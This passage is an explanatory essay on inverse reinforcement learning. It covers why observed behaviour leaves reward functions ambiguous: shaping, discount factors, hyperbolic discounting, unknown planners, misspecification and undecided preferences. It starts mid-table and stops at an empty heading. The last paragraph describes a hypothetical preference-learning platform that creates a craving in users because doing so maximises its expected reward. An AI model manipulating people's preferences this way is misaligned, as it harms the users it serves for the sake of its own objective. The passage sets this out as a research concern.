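| Stay in house | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| House to flat | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

A hand calculation gives the same advantages under both sets of rewards. Under the original rewards, living in the house forever is worth 10, so the flat is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting a year in the flat before moving is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 0.9 less than moving now. Leaving the house is also worth 8.1, which is 1.9 less than staying. Under the shaped rewards, the house is worth 0 and the flat is worth 9. Waiting in the flat is again worth 8.1, which is 0.9 less than moving now. Leaving the house is worth −10 + 8.1 = −1.9, which is 1.9 less than staying.

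One reward function describes a person who enjoys living in the house, and the other describes a person who enjoys moving in, gets nothing from living there, and would hate to move out. With β = 1, both people move from the flat to the house 71% of the time and stay in the house 87% of the time.

The same thing happens with any potentials, because the added terms cancel. Each step adds γΦ(s′), the next step subtracts Φ(s′), and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Over a whole lifetime, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The starting state is already fixed when a person chooses an action, so this term cannot favour one action over another.

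The difference between the rewards matters to anyone who chooses the person's starting state. Suppose a housing agency decides where a new tenant begins, and starting in the house does not count as moving in. Under the original rewards, the house is worth 10 and the flat 9, so the agency should offer the house. Under the shaped rewards, the house is worth 0 and the flat 9, so it should offer the flat. The agency cannot tell which offer is right from the tenant's later moves, because they fit both sets of rewards equally well.

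Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds exactly 1 to the reward at each step. This holds only if the process never ends. If a party guest can leave, and gains and loses nothing afterwards, the potential of having left must be 0. Adding 1 to the reward for every step at the party then makes the guest stay longer.

### What each kind of behaviour leaves open

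Shaping is one of several invariances that Skalse and colleagues list. The simplest is positive scaling, R₂ = cR₁ with c > 0, which is like switching from dollars to cents.

Redistribution over successor states keeps the expected immediate reward of each action but divides it differently among the possible results. If S′ is the random next state, the condition is

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every s and a.

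Redistribution can also give any reward at all to a step that never happens.

The broadest class consists of optimality-preserving changes, which keep the set of best actions in each state and nothing else. R₂ is such a change of R₁ if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were best under R₁. Ψ plays the part of a new long-run value, and the investigator can choose it freely. In the housing example, let Ψ be 0 for both homes. Moving into the house and staying there must then have a reward of 0, while the other two steps can have any negative rewards, such as −1 for staying in the flat and −1,000 for leaving the house. A perfectly optimal person with these rewards acts exactly like one who simply enjoys the house.

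| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Long-run value of every action, as numbers | Redistribution |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational or MCE person, with β known | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Policy of an optimal person who sometimes takes each of the best actions | Every optimality-preserving change, including scaling, shaping and redistribution |

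These results are exact, so no other changes to the reward leave the data the same. The last row assumes that the person never systematically avoids an action that is tied for best. Without this assumption, the all-zero reward would again fit any behaviour. The table also assumes that the investigator sees the whole policy. Records of what people actually did contain no information about rewards in situations they could never reach, and an optimal person may also avoid many situations that they could reach.

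A person's mistakes can show how large the rewards are. An optimal person always moves to the house, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 moves 71% of the time, and would move 86% of the time if every reward doubled. This is why scaling does not appear in the second row. But the investigator has to know β to use this information, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the figure at 71%.

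All the changes in the table leave the best actions the same, as long as the environment and discount factor don't change. So if a delivery company learns a reward function from its drivers and uses it to plan optimal routes on the same roads, its data are sufficient for that decision.

### Rewards that fail in a new environment

A trainee doctor can take a safe post near home, worth 7, or join a placement scheme that sends half its members to a city hospital and half to a rural one. Under one reward function, the city is worth 10 and the countryside 0, and under another the values are reversed. Everything afterwards is the same.

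The scheme is worth 5 on average in both cases. Whichever hospital they prefer, an optimal trainee always takes the safe post, and a Boltzmann-rational trainee with β = 1 takes it 88% of the time. The two reward functions are redistributions of each other, so no record of these choices can distinguish them.

Then the rural hospital closes and the scheme sends everyone to the city. The scheme is now worth 10 to the trainee who likes the city and 0 to the one who dislikes it. Wrongly recommending the scheme leaves the trainee who dislikes the city 7 worse off, and wrongly recommending the safe post leaves the other trainee 3 worse off. Better computers and longer records from before the closure would not improve the advice.

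Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any true reward function and any change in transition probabilities. For each state and action whose transition probabilities change, any number can be chosen as a target. Some redistribution of the true rewards has these targets as its expected rewards in the new environment but looks identical to the true rewards in the old one. The targets can make any of the affected actions look attractive, so the old data alone give no guarantee about which actions the learned reward function will favour there.

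The proof uses two equations. If x is the reward for the city and y the reward for the countryside, the old data require 0.5x + 0.5y = 5. If the scheme now sends a fraction p to the city, the target T requires px + (1 − p)y = T. As long as p is not 0.5, some x and y satisfy both equations for any T.

A small change in the odds is enough for the theorem, but the rewards it needs may be absurdly large. If the city's share rises from 50% to 51%, the scheme looks worth 100 only if the rewards are 4,755 for the city and −4,745 for the countryside. If the investigator knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 10, the scheme's value after the same change must be between 4.9 and 5.1, so the safe post remains the right recommendation. Limits on the size of rewards can thus preserve transfer between similar environments, though they do not help the trainee when the rural hospital closes.

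The theorem also depends on rewards that vary with the successor state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, it can't be redistributed among successor states. In the example, joining the scheme would then earn the same reward wherever it led. That might describe someone who enjoys the application process, but not someone who cares where they work.

An investigator could instead treat each hospital as a state with its own reward, but choices at even odds would still depend only on the average value of the two hospitals. Skalse and colleagues note that modellers can usually rewrite successor-dependent rewards by adding states in this way, but may have no data about the added states. The expected rewards are now partly constrained, but the long-run values of the hospitals are still ambiguous.

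### Watching people in several environments

The ambiguity about the trainee would have been easy to resolve before the closure. Suppose the scheme sends 60% of its members to the city for one year. The scheme is then worth 6 to a trainee who likes the city and 4 to one who likes the countryside. An optimal trainee still takes the safe post in both cases. A Boltzmann-rational trainee with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if they like the city and 95% of the time if they like the countryside.

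If the investigator sees the trainee choose the safe post 88% of the time at even odds and 73% of the time at 60:40, the scheme must be 2 worse than the safe post in the first case and 1 worse in the second. Solving the two equations puts the city 3 above the safe post and the countryside 7 below it. These values are enough to predict the trainee's choices at any odds, including after the closure. With ten hospitals, the investigator would need at least ten suitably different sets of odds.

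Cao and colleagues work out what a second environment adds for MCE planners whose reward depends on the state and the action. With one environment, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)v(s′),

where π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, P gives the transition probabilities, and v is any function of the state. A count gives the same result. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. One free number per state remains.

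Now suppose two people have the same rewards but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Write P̃ and γ̃ for those of the second person. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s, a)w̃(s′), for all s and a,

holds only when w or w̃ is constant across states. In that case the two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potentials. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same new reward function, that function fits both people, and nobody can tell it from the true one.

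In the housing example, two discount factors are enough to tell the original rewards from the shaped ones. At 0.9, an MCE person with β = 1 moves from the flat to the house 67% of the time under both. At 0.5, the person moves 59% of the time under the original rewards and 99% under the shaped ones. The less patient person gives little weight to future years in the house but would still want an immediate reward of 9 for moving in.

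A deadline can also distinguish the two reward functions, using only one person's behaviour. In the last year, when no later years count, the person in the flat is indifferent about moving under the original rewards but moves almost every time under the shaped rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that, in sufficiently varied environments, behaviour up to a deadline again determines the reward function up to a constant, provided that the rewards do not change over time and the investigator knows what the final state is worth.

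The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Build a matrix with one row of blocks for each action a,

[ I − γ₁P¹_a   I − γ₂P²_a ],

where the superscripts mark the two environments. With |S| states, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent rows it contains, is 2|S| − 1. If only the discount factor differs, it is enough to stack the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, and check that the rank is |S| − 1. In the housing example the difference between moving and staying has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its rank is 1, as required for two states.

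In simulations on a 100-square grid, Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held when a random slip happened 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. It also held when the environments differed only in discount factor. When the transition probabilities are estimated, the matrix must meet the condition by a margin, because tiny errors can make its rank look higher than it is. Two nearly identical environments may therefore determine the reward in theory but, because of this sampling limit, require an impractical amount of data.

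Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can build any environment at all. They assume an optimal person and rewards that depend only on the state. The method has two stages:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the person choose between the two in each pair. Repeat with the winners until one best state remains, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds, halving the range each time, until the person is nearly indifferent.

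One environment can present many of these choices, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,024 states and an accuracy of 1% of the range, it takes 27 environments, with 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to find the odds. The resulting reward function is unique up to scale and an added constant, unless the person is indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh call this much control over environments unrealistic. When an experimenter can use only some environments, they propose always trying the one guaranteed to shrink the set of remaining reward functions the most.

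### Facts about preferences that behaviour never reveals

Observing behaviour in an unlimited number of environments can still leave the reward function undetermined. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any setting with an exogenous variable, meaning a part of the state that changes regardless of what people do, such as the weather. A farmer may or may not enjoy sunshine for its own sake. Since no action changes the weather, an extra reward for sunny days has no effect on what the farmer plants, in any climate. The ambiguity is harmless while the decisions concern planting, but it matters if somebody offers to move the farmer to a sunnier region, because the weather then depends on an action.

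A decision often doesn't require fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which observing someone in two environments allows correct planning in a third. Roughly, watching the person in the third environment must add no information about the reward beyond what the first two provide. The trainee doctor example meets this condition, since two sets of odds allow prediction at any other odds.

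Their simulations include a grid with wind that blows people off course. The observations never determined the reward function, but watching four people under different wind patterns was enough to plan optimally under any other pattern. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the rank of the matrix was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward function. Data from two levels of economic volatility still allowed correct prediction at a third level, fifteen times the higher of the two.

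Assumptions about the reward can replace extra environments. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the company's reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the same two environments determined all the weights exactly. This helps only if the sum includes the right terms. If the company also cared about its reputation, the investigator would have to think of adding a term for it.

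Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that, under this assumption, one environment is sometimes enough to determine the reward up to a constant. But data can contradict the assumption. In the housing example, it implies that the advantage of moving into the house over waiting equals the advantage of staying there over leaving. These advantages are 0.9 and 1.9, so an investigator who saw them could reject the assumption.

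### Unknown discount factors

So far we have assumed that the investigator knows how much the person discounts the future, but behaviour in one environment does not reveal this either. Another person might ignore the future completely (γ = 0) and receive a reward of 0 for moving into the house or staying there, −0.9 for staying in the flat and −1.9 for leaving the house. These rewards equal the advantages in the earlier table, so this person makes the same Boltzmann-rational choices as the patient one.

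The two people would react differently to a change in policy. Suppose the council pays a yearly grant worth 1 to anyone who stays in a house. With β = 1, the patient person now moves out of the flat 86% of the time instead of 71%. The person who ignores the future still moves 71% of the time, because the grant arrives only later.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) studies this problem in dynamic discrete choice. With J states and K actions, its model has 2JK equations for 2JK + J + 1 unknowns, so identification requires at least J + 1 further restrictions. Most applied studies avoid the difficulty by fixing the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. Studies that estimate it often find lower values.

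The housing example has two states and therefore needs three restrictions. Suppose the investigator knows that every step except staying in the house has a reward of 0. Let r be the unknown reward for staying. The house is then worth r more than the flat, so moving in now beats waiting by γr, and staying beats leaving by r + γr. Setting these equal to the observed 0.9 and 1.9 gives r = 1 and γ = 0.9. Only the patient explanation remains, but this conclusion depends on the three zero rewards as much as on the data.

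To narrow down the discount factor, Hao and colleagues use restrictions from economic theory, such as profits that rise with prices or costs that grow in proportion to size. If the restrictions include more independent equalities than there are states, the discount factor usually has to be a root of a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of states, which leaves a short list of candidates. Inequalities give a range instead. Hao and colleagues applied the method to farmers in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, the researchers assumed only that the payoff from a crop rises with its market profitability. The discount factors that fit ran from 0.681 to 0.848, all below the values that most studies assume.

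### Preferences that change as time passes

All the results so far use exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls quickly at first and slowly later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the theory to discounting of any form.

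Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile at the start, since −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has paid and is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

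An investigator therefore has to know how the person deals with the reversal. A resolute person keeps to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naïve person buys it expecting to exercise, but later goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they don't buy it. Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each type.

Knowing the right version still leaves the reward ambiguous. Suppose the investigator knows that the person is naïve, with k = 1 and β = 1, and sees them buy the membership 73% of the time and exercise on 27% of visits. Both the rewards above and a second set, with 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits, produce these figures. Someone with the second set likes having a membership but gains nothing from using it.

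The difference matters to a friend who wants to help the person follow a more patient plan, such as one with exponential discounting at 0.9. Under the first set of rewards, the best patient plan is to buy the membership and exercise, so the friend should encourage the person to exercise. Under the second set, the best patient plan is to buy the membership and go home.

This is an instance of a theorem by Skalse and Abate, which covers environments that always end within a fixed number of steps and in which actions affect at least one state before the end. Suppose the weight of the next step relative to the present differs between the observed person and the intended plan, as with 1/2 and 0.9 here. Then for every reward function there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but a different plan. The theorem also applies to two exponential discounters, so rewards learned from someone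 with a discount factor of 0.9 may give the wrong plan for a factor of 0.99. Matching the weight of the next step is not always enough, because discount functions that differ at later steps still cause the problem in some environments.

One more choice would help the friend. Suppose the gym also sells, at the same price, a membership that forces its owner to exercise. A naïve person with the first set of rewards expects to exercise anyway, so they pick this membership over the ordinary one half the time. With the second set of rewards, they pick it 38% of the time.

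## Unknown mistakes and unsettled preferences

The friend at the gym knew that the other person was naïve and how steeply they discounted the future. Investigators rarely know that much, so they usually have to infer both the planner and the reward function from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

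An investigator who already knows the environment and a person's whole policy π would learn nothing more by watching the person for longer. A planner p can be any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) explains the person if p(R) = π.

### Every reward function fits some planner

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. This holds because p can be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

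A party guest with this planner would eat the chips whether they loved chips, hated them or only wanted to go home. This account of the guest is implausible, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out. A more believable planner, such as one that gives in to every impulse, creates the same problem.

Extra environments remove many ambiguities when the investigator knows the planner, but they don't help here because the planner in the proof can return the observed behaviour in each of them.

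Assigning probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose an investigator thinks that 99% of guests do what they want and 1% do the opposite. Seeing a guest eat chips is then evidence, by 99 to 1, that the guest likes them. If the investigator thinks the split is 50:50, the same behaviour is no evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the assumed mix of planners and, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, later behaviour can't correct that assumption.

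### Half of the worst possible regret

An assistant that knows nothing about the planner could still try to limit the damage. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound on how well this can work for machines whose reward signal may be wrong in any way, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply that result to preference inference.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the highest return any policy can achieve under R, m the lowest, and v the return of the assistant's policy.

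- If R is the true reward function, the assistant's regret is M − v.
- If −R is the true one, the best achievable return is −m and the assistant gets −v, so its regret is v − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under R. Choosing the R that makes M − m largest therefore shows that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum regret any policy can have.

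For example, suppose one guest values refilling the bowl at 5 and removing it at −5, and another guest has the reverse values. A host who always refills has a regret of 0 with the first guest and 10 with the second. A host who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 5 with either guest, and no strategy guarantees less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a person wants to be in one of two places and the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant can do no better than alternate, which loses half of the achievable value.

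The bound requires that every reward function and its negative both be possible. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because it assumes no connection between the signal and the truth, and they take it as a reason to state that connection precisely. An assistant that could rule out just the most harmful reversals might do much better than half.

### Competent players and incompetent losers

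A chess player who wins every tournament might want to win and be very good at it. But the player would make the same moves if they wanted to lose and were so bad at it that they always chose the worst move for losing.

In general, define the anti-rational version of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

because the two minus signs cancel. This works for noisy planners too, since reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves every probability in the Boltzmann model unchanged.

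Asking the chess player what they want would not help. Saying "I want to win" is also an action, and a player who wants to lose but chooses moves badly would choose their words just as badly.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Most people would dismiss the incompetent loser as a needlessly complicated theory. When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test this principle in its most general form, which measures an explanation's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

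1. From any pair (p, R) that explains the person, a few extra lines of code produce the policy π, by running p on R. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. From π, a few extra lines produce degenerate pairs, which fit perfectly but are useless. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner that always returns π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both signs.
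3. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

Under these pairs, the guest wants nothing, wants exactly what they do, or hates everything they do and always picks what they hate most. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart (−p, −R) of about the same length, since only two signs change.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation of a person is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps above take at most c bits, for some small c. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

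The proof shows that the sensible pair's simplicity advantage over the degenerate ones can't exceed about c bits, but even a small c could make the sensible pair much more probable. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a 10-bit advantage multiplies the odds by 1,024. Concluding that the degenerate pairs are more probable also requires the sensible pair to be much more complex than the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

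Their evidence for it is that a sensible pair has to settle many details that the policy leaves open. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person must state how much of each price was a mistake. People in different cultures also judge such matters differently, and the same person may judge differently on another day. This evidence is suggestive, but the shortest description of a person's behaviour might itself include something like wants and plans, and the sensible pair would then be easy to extract from it.

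Other measures of simplicity do no better. If running time counts as well as length, the zero-reward pair is still among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the zero reward, and limiting the planner's alone favours the planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

A reader quoted in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* objected that the argument compares abstract pairs, whereas a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes might be simpler than one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replied that having a preference is an interpretation that observers choose, not a fact about the physical person. This claim goes further than the theorem, which concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour. Two brains could produce identical behaviour but work differently, and the difference might affect what their owners want.

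### A wrong guess about pi

Suppose a quiz show asks a contestant whether the ten-billionth digit of pi is odd or even. A wrong answer costs the contestant their life savings. They say "even", and the digit is odd.

The digit is a mathematical fact, so no chance was involved. An investigator who assumes the contestant had unlimited thinking power, and so would have worked out the digit, must conclude that the contestant wanted to lose the money. But the answer also fits a contestant who wanted to keep the money and couldn't do the calculation.

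Giving the investigator a faster computer doesn't help, because the contestant is the one who hasn't computed the digit. The investigator may already know it, which only makes the contestant's answer look more perverse.

If these are the only two explanations, asking more questions would help. A contestant who knows the digits and wants to lose will answer wrongly every time, while a guesser will be wrong half the time. If one contestant in a million wants to lose, a single wrong answer only raises the odds to about two in a million, but 20 wrong answers in a row make the two explanations about equally likely. Easy questions also help, because a contestant who wants to keep the money will say that the first digit after the decimal point is odd.

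These tests assume that people choose better when a question takes less thought. Without that assumption, a contestant who wants to lose could choose against that goal on easy questions and guess on hard ones, giving the same answers as a contestant who wants to win. The assumption is plausible, and an investigator could build it in by modelling people as optimisers with limited computing time. But the model would have to match human limits, which differ from a computer's. People recognise faces at once but struggle with long division, and irrelevant numbers distort the prices they put on things even when there is very little to calculate.

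### Assumptions that people already share

People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. If someone is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, almost every witness will infer that the person is angry, not that they are trying to be friendly and doing it badly. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

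In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes to extract these assumptions and give them to machines, and calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A critic in the discussion replied that the assumptions are as hard to identify as the preferences, because investigators can learn about both only from behaviour, such as statements that somebody is angry or drunk. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but did not think it impossible.

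Armstrong suggests using a different kind of data, the inner workings of the decision. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to please Bob by losing and expect his hand to be better. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell these explanations apart by reading the code. One version would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's confident manner and call if it is below half.

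Reading the code works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and brains have no such labels. Armstrong would look for the mental models in which people mark outcomes as better or worse, and would assume that these marks are the raw material of preferences. The critic considered this the most promising approach but doubted that neuroscience could carry it out within ten years. Someone would also have to decide which models count, because people can model a friend's wishes as well as their own.

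### A known family of mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) take a more practical approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They assume that the planner belongs to a family of noisy planners that may have false beliefs and may be naïve or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. A computer then calculates the probability of each combination of wants, beliefs and planner. Every planner in the family tends to favour what the person wants, so the assumption excludes the anti-rational twin from the start.

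In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks through a small town three times and eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that only counts choices infers a preference for doughnuts. But on the way to the café, the person takes a detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop, as someone who expects to be tempted would. Their model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

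Of the 50 people who were also asked, 27 (54%) chose the café, which is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the model. The result does suggest that many people don't just count choices. The comparison is also a limited test of accuracy, because it measures agreement with human judges, and nobody knows what the imaginary diner really wanted.

A known mistake can even be more informative than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a walker who could risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational walker stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer learns which one that is.

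### Learning the planner from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, since a person could be anti-rational in all of them. They therefore also assumed either that the investigator knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

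Researchers simulated 12 kinds of people with different biases and amounts of noise, each moving around thousands of small grid worlds, and trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned. They then measured how much of the best possible reward a good planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67% |
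| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 3% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the network began as an optimal planner, which is how Shah and colleagues imposed the assumption that people are close to optimal. Without this start, the network predicted an optimal person's actions in new mazes more accurately (72% instead of 64%), but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. This result supports Christiano's point about accuracy.

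The second-best method in the table fell short because the neural network planned imperfectly. An exact planner that wrongly assumed that people act optimally scored between 88% and 99% for the six kinds of people without random noise, at least as well as the network in nearly every case. It scored 9% for a person who was optimal except for Boltzmann noise. Better networks would reduce the planning errors, which come from limited computation, but they would not replace the assumption about people.

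The method that used known rewards had them for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks. Known rewards are easy to supply in a simulation, but with real people someone would first have to establish thousands of true preferences. Shah and colleagues also warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks.

### Planners that are slightly wrong

Any model of human planning will be somewhat inaccurate, and in the worst case a small error in the model causes a large error in the inferred preferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. It proves that, for the optimal, Boltzmann and MCE planners, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can produce a distance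 of at least 0.5.

In the choice between the flat and the house by the sea, suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 but the investigator assumes 0.89. The following rewards then fit the behaviour exactly: 890 for moving into the house, −110 for each year of staying there, −0.9 for each year of staying in the flat and −1,001.9 for leaving the house. These rewards include potential shaping that cancels out at 0.89 but not at 0.9. If a colleague later corrects the discount factor but keeps the rewards, staying in the flat forever is worth −9 and moving into the house and staying there is worth −100, so the colleague would advise someone who loves the house to stay in the flat.

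This example, like the one with the small change in the hospital odds, needs enormous rewards. If the house had a potential of 10 instead of 1,000, the advice would still be correct after the change to 0.9. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one stays in the set.

An error in β, by contrast, does not change how policies are ranked, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that inference assuming a Boltzmann planner is robust to many kinds of error, while inference assuming an optimal planner is robust to none.

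Small errors in the measured policy can also matter. If a person with β = 1 picks the first of two options 50.1% of the time, the first option is worth 0.004 more to them than the second. If they pick it 49.9% of the time, it is worth 0.004 less. Skalse and Abate's scale treats these as opposite reward functions, although this person would lose almost nothing by getting the worse option. A very erratic person, with β = 0.001, would lose more, because the same percentages would then mean a difference of 4.

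Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a tiny error that ruins the inference, but it has to distort the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. If the behaviour instead responds smoothly to the reward parameters, in a sense measured by a constant c, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the planner,

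where the planner's error is the average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour. With c = 0.5 and a planner error of 0.01, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 0.04. Halving the planner's error halves the bound, so psychologists who improve models of human behaviour also improve the guarantee. Tests with simulated biases and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game agreed with this.

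The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function. This assumption rules out the potential shaping behind the housing example. They also show that their smoothness condition can fail in simple navigation problems. Their bound is therefore most useful where other assumptions or data have already made the reward unambiguous.

A planner model can also leave out something that affects behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that the learned reward may absorb the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model omits. For example, a wheelchair user who never takes the train because the station has no lift would appear to dislike trains.

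### Aiming only to avoid catastrophe

An assistant might not need to know everything people want. If it helped design a city and only had to avoid killing or disempowering the residents, it could leave most questions about parks and housing open. It would need to understand only the mistakes that are relevant to such disasters.

This works if every preference that still fits the data classes the same outcomes as disasters. The theorem on planners shows that behaviour alone won't produce such agreement, since someone who appears to avoid danger carefully could be trying to reach it and failing. So even this target needs a normative assumption, though almost everybody would accept it. Settling for this target also gives up much of the benefit, because knowing that people don't want to die doesn't help choose between two safe designs.

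### People who have not made up their minds

All the methods so far look for a reward function that the person already has, but some people may not have one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single utility scale neglects values that people cannot compare, and that a rational person need not have such a scale.

A tenant choosing between a flat by the sea and one near their family took the seaside flat when it cost £100 a month more, but refused one that cost £300 more. The investigator concludes that the most the tenant would pay for the seaside is between £100 and £300 extra a month. If the tenant has a definite limit, this range reflects the investigator's ignorance, and the tenant's response to an offer at £200 would halve the range.

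Another tenant has no definite limit. Below £100 they choose the sea, above £300 they choose their family, and in between they can't say. More offers would locate the ends of this range more precisely but wouldn't reduce it to a single figure. The range correctly describes the tenant, and an investigator who reported £200 would be making up a preference.

A set of reward functions whose limits range from £100 to £300 can represent the undecided tenant. The tenant prefers one flat to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher reward. This differs from indifference, because any small discount would decide the choice for an indifferent person, but £20 off the rent at £200 would not decide it for this tenant.

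Whether we can tell the two tenants apart by their choices again depends on the planner. Suppose a landlord insists on an answer, and the tenant picks each flat about half the time at every price between £100 and £300. The tenant could be undecided, or could have a settled limit of £200 but not bother to think when less than £100 is at stake. An adviser could save the tenant with a settled limit some effort by recommending the sea flat below £200, but no such recommendation would be correct for the undecided tenant. Letting tenants answer "I can't decide" would provide better evidence, assuming they use that answer when they are undecided and not when they don't want to think.

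Preferences can also form during the questioning. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often assemble preferences on the spot, and that their answers depend on the question's wording and on whether it asks them to choose, rate or set a price. Choosing can also change what people want, mostly when their initial preference was weak. If the undecided tenant takes the seaside flat, they may come to value the sea more. The investigator would then later find a preference that its own question helped to create.

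A machine that learns preferences could exploit this. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an assistant that can override what a person wants, as a manipulative advertisement does. Suppose a platform can create a craving that is easy to satisfy, and it assigns a 2% probability to the craving counting as the user's real preference. Leaving the user alone is worth 10. Creating and satisfying the craving is worth 1,000 if it counts and nothing if it doesn't, for an expected value of 20. A platform that maximises expected reward therefore creates the craving, even though it assigns a 98% probability to this doing the user no good.

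### What people would want after reflection

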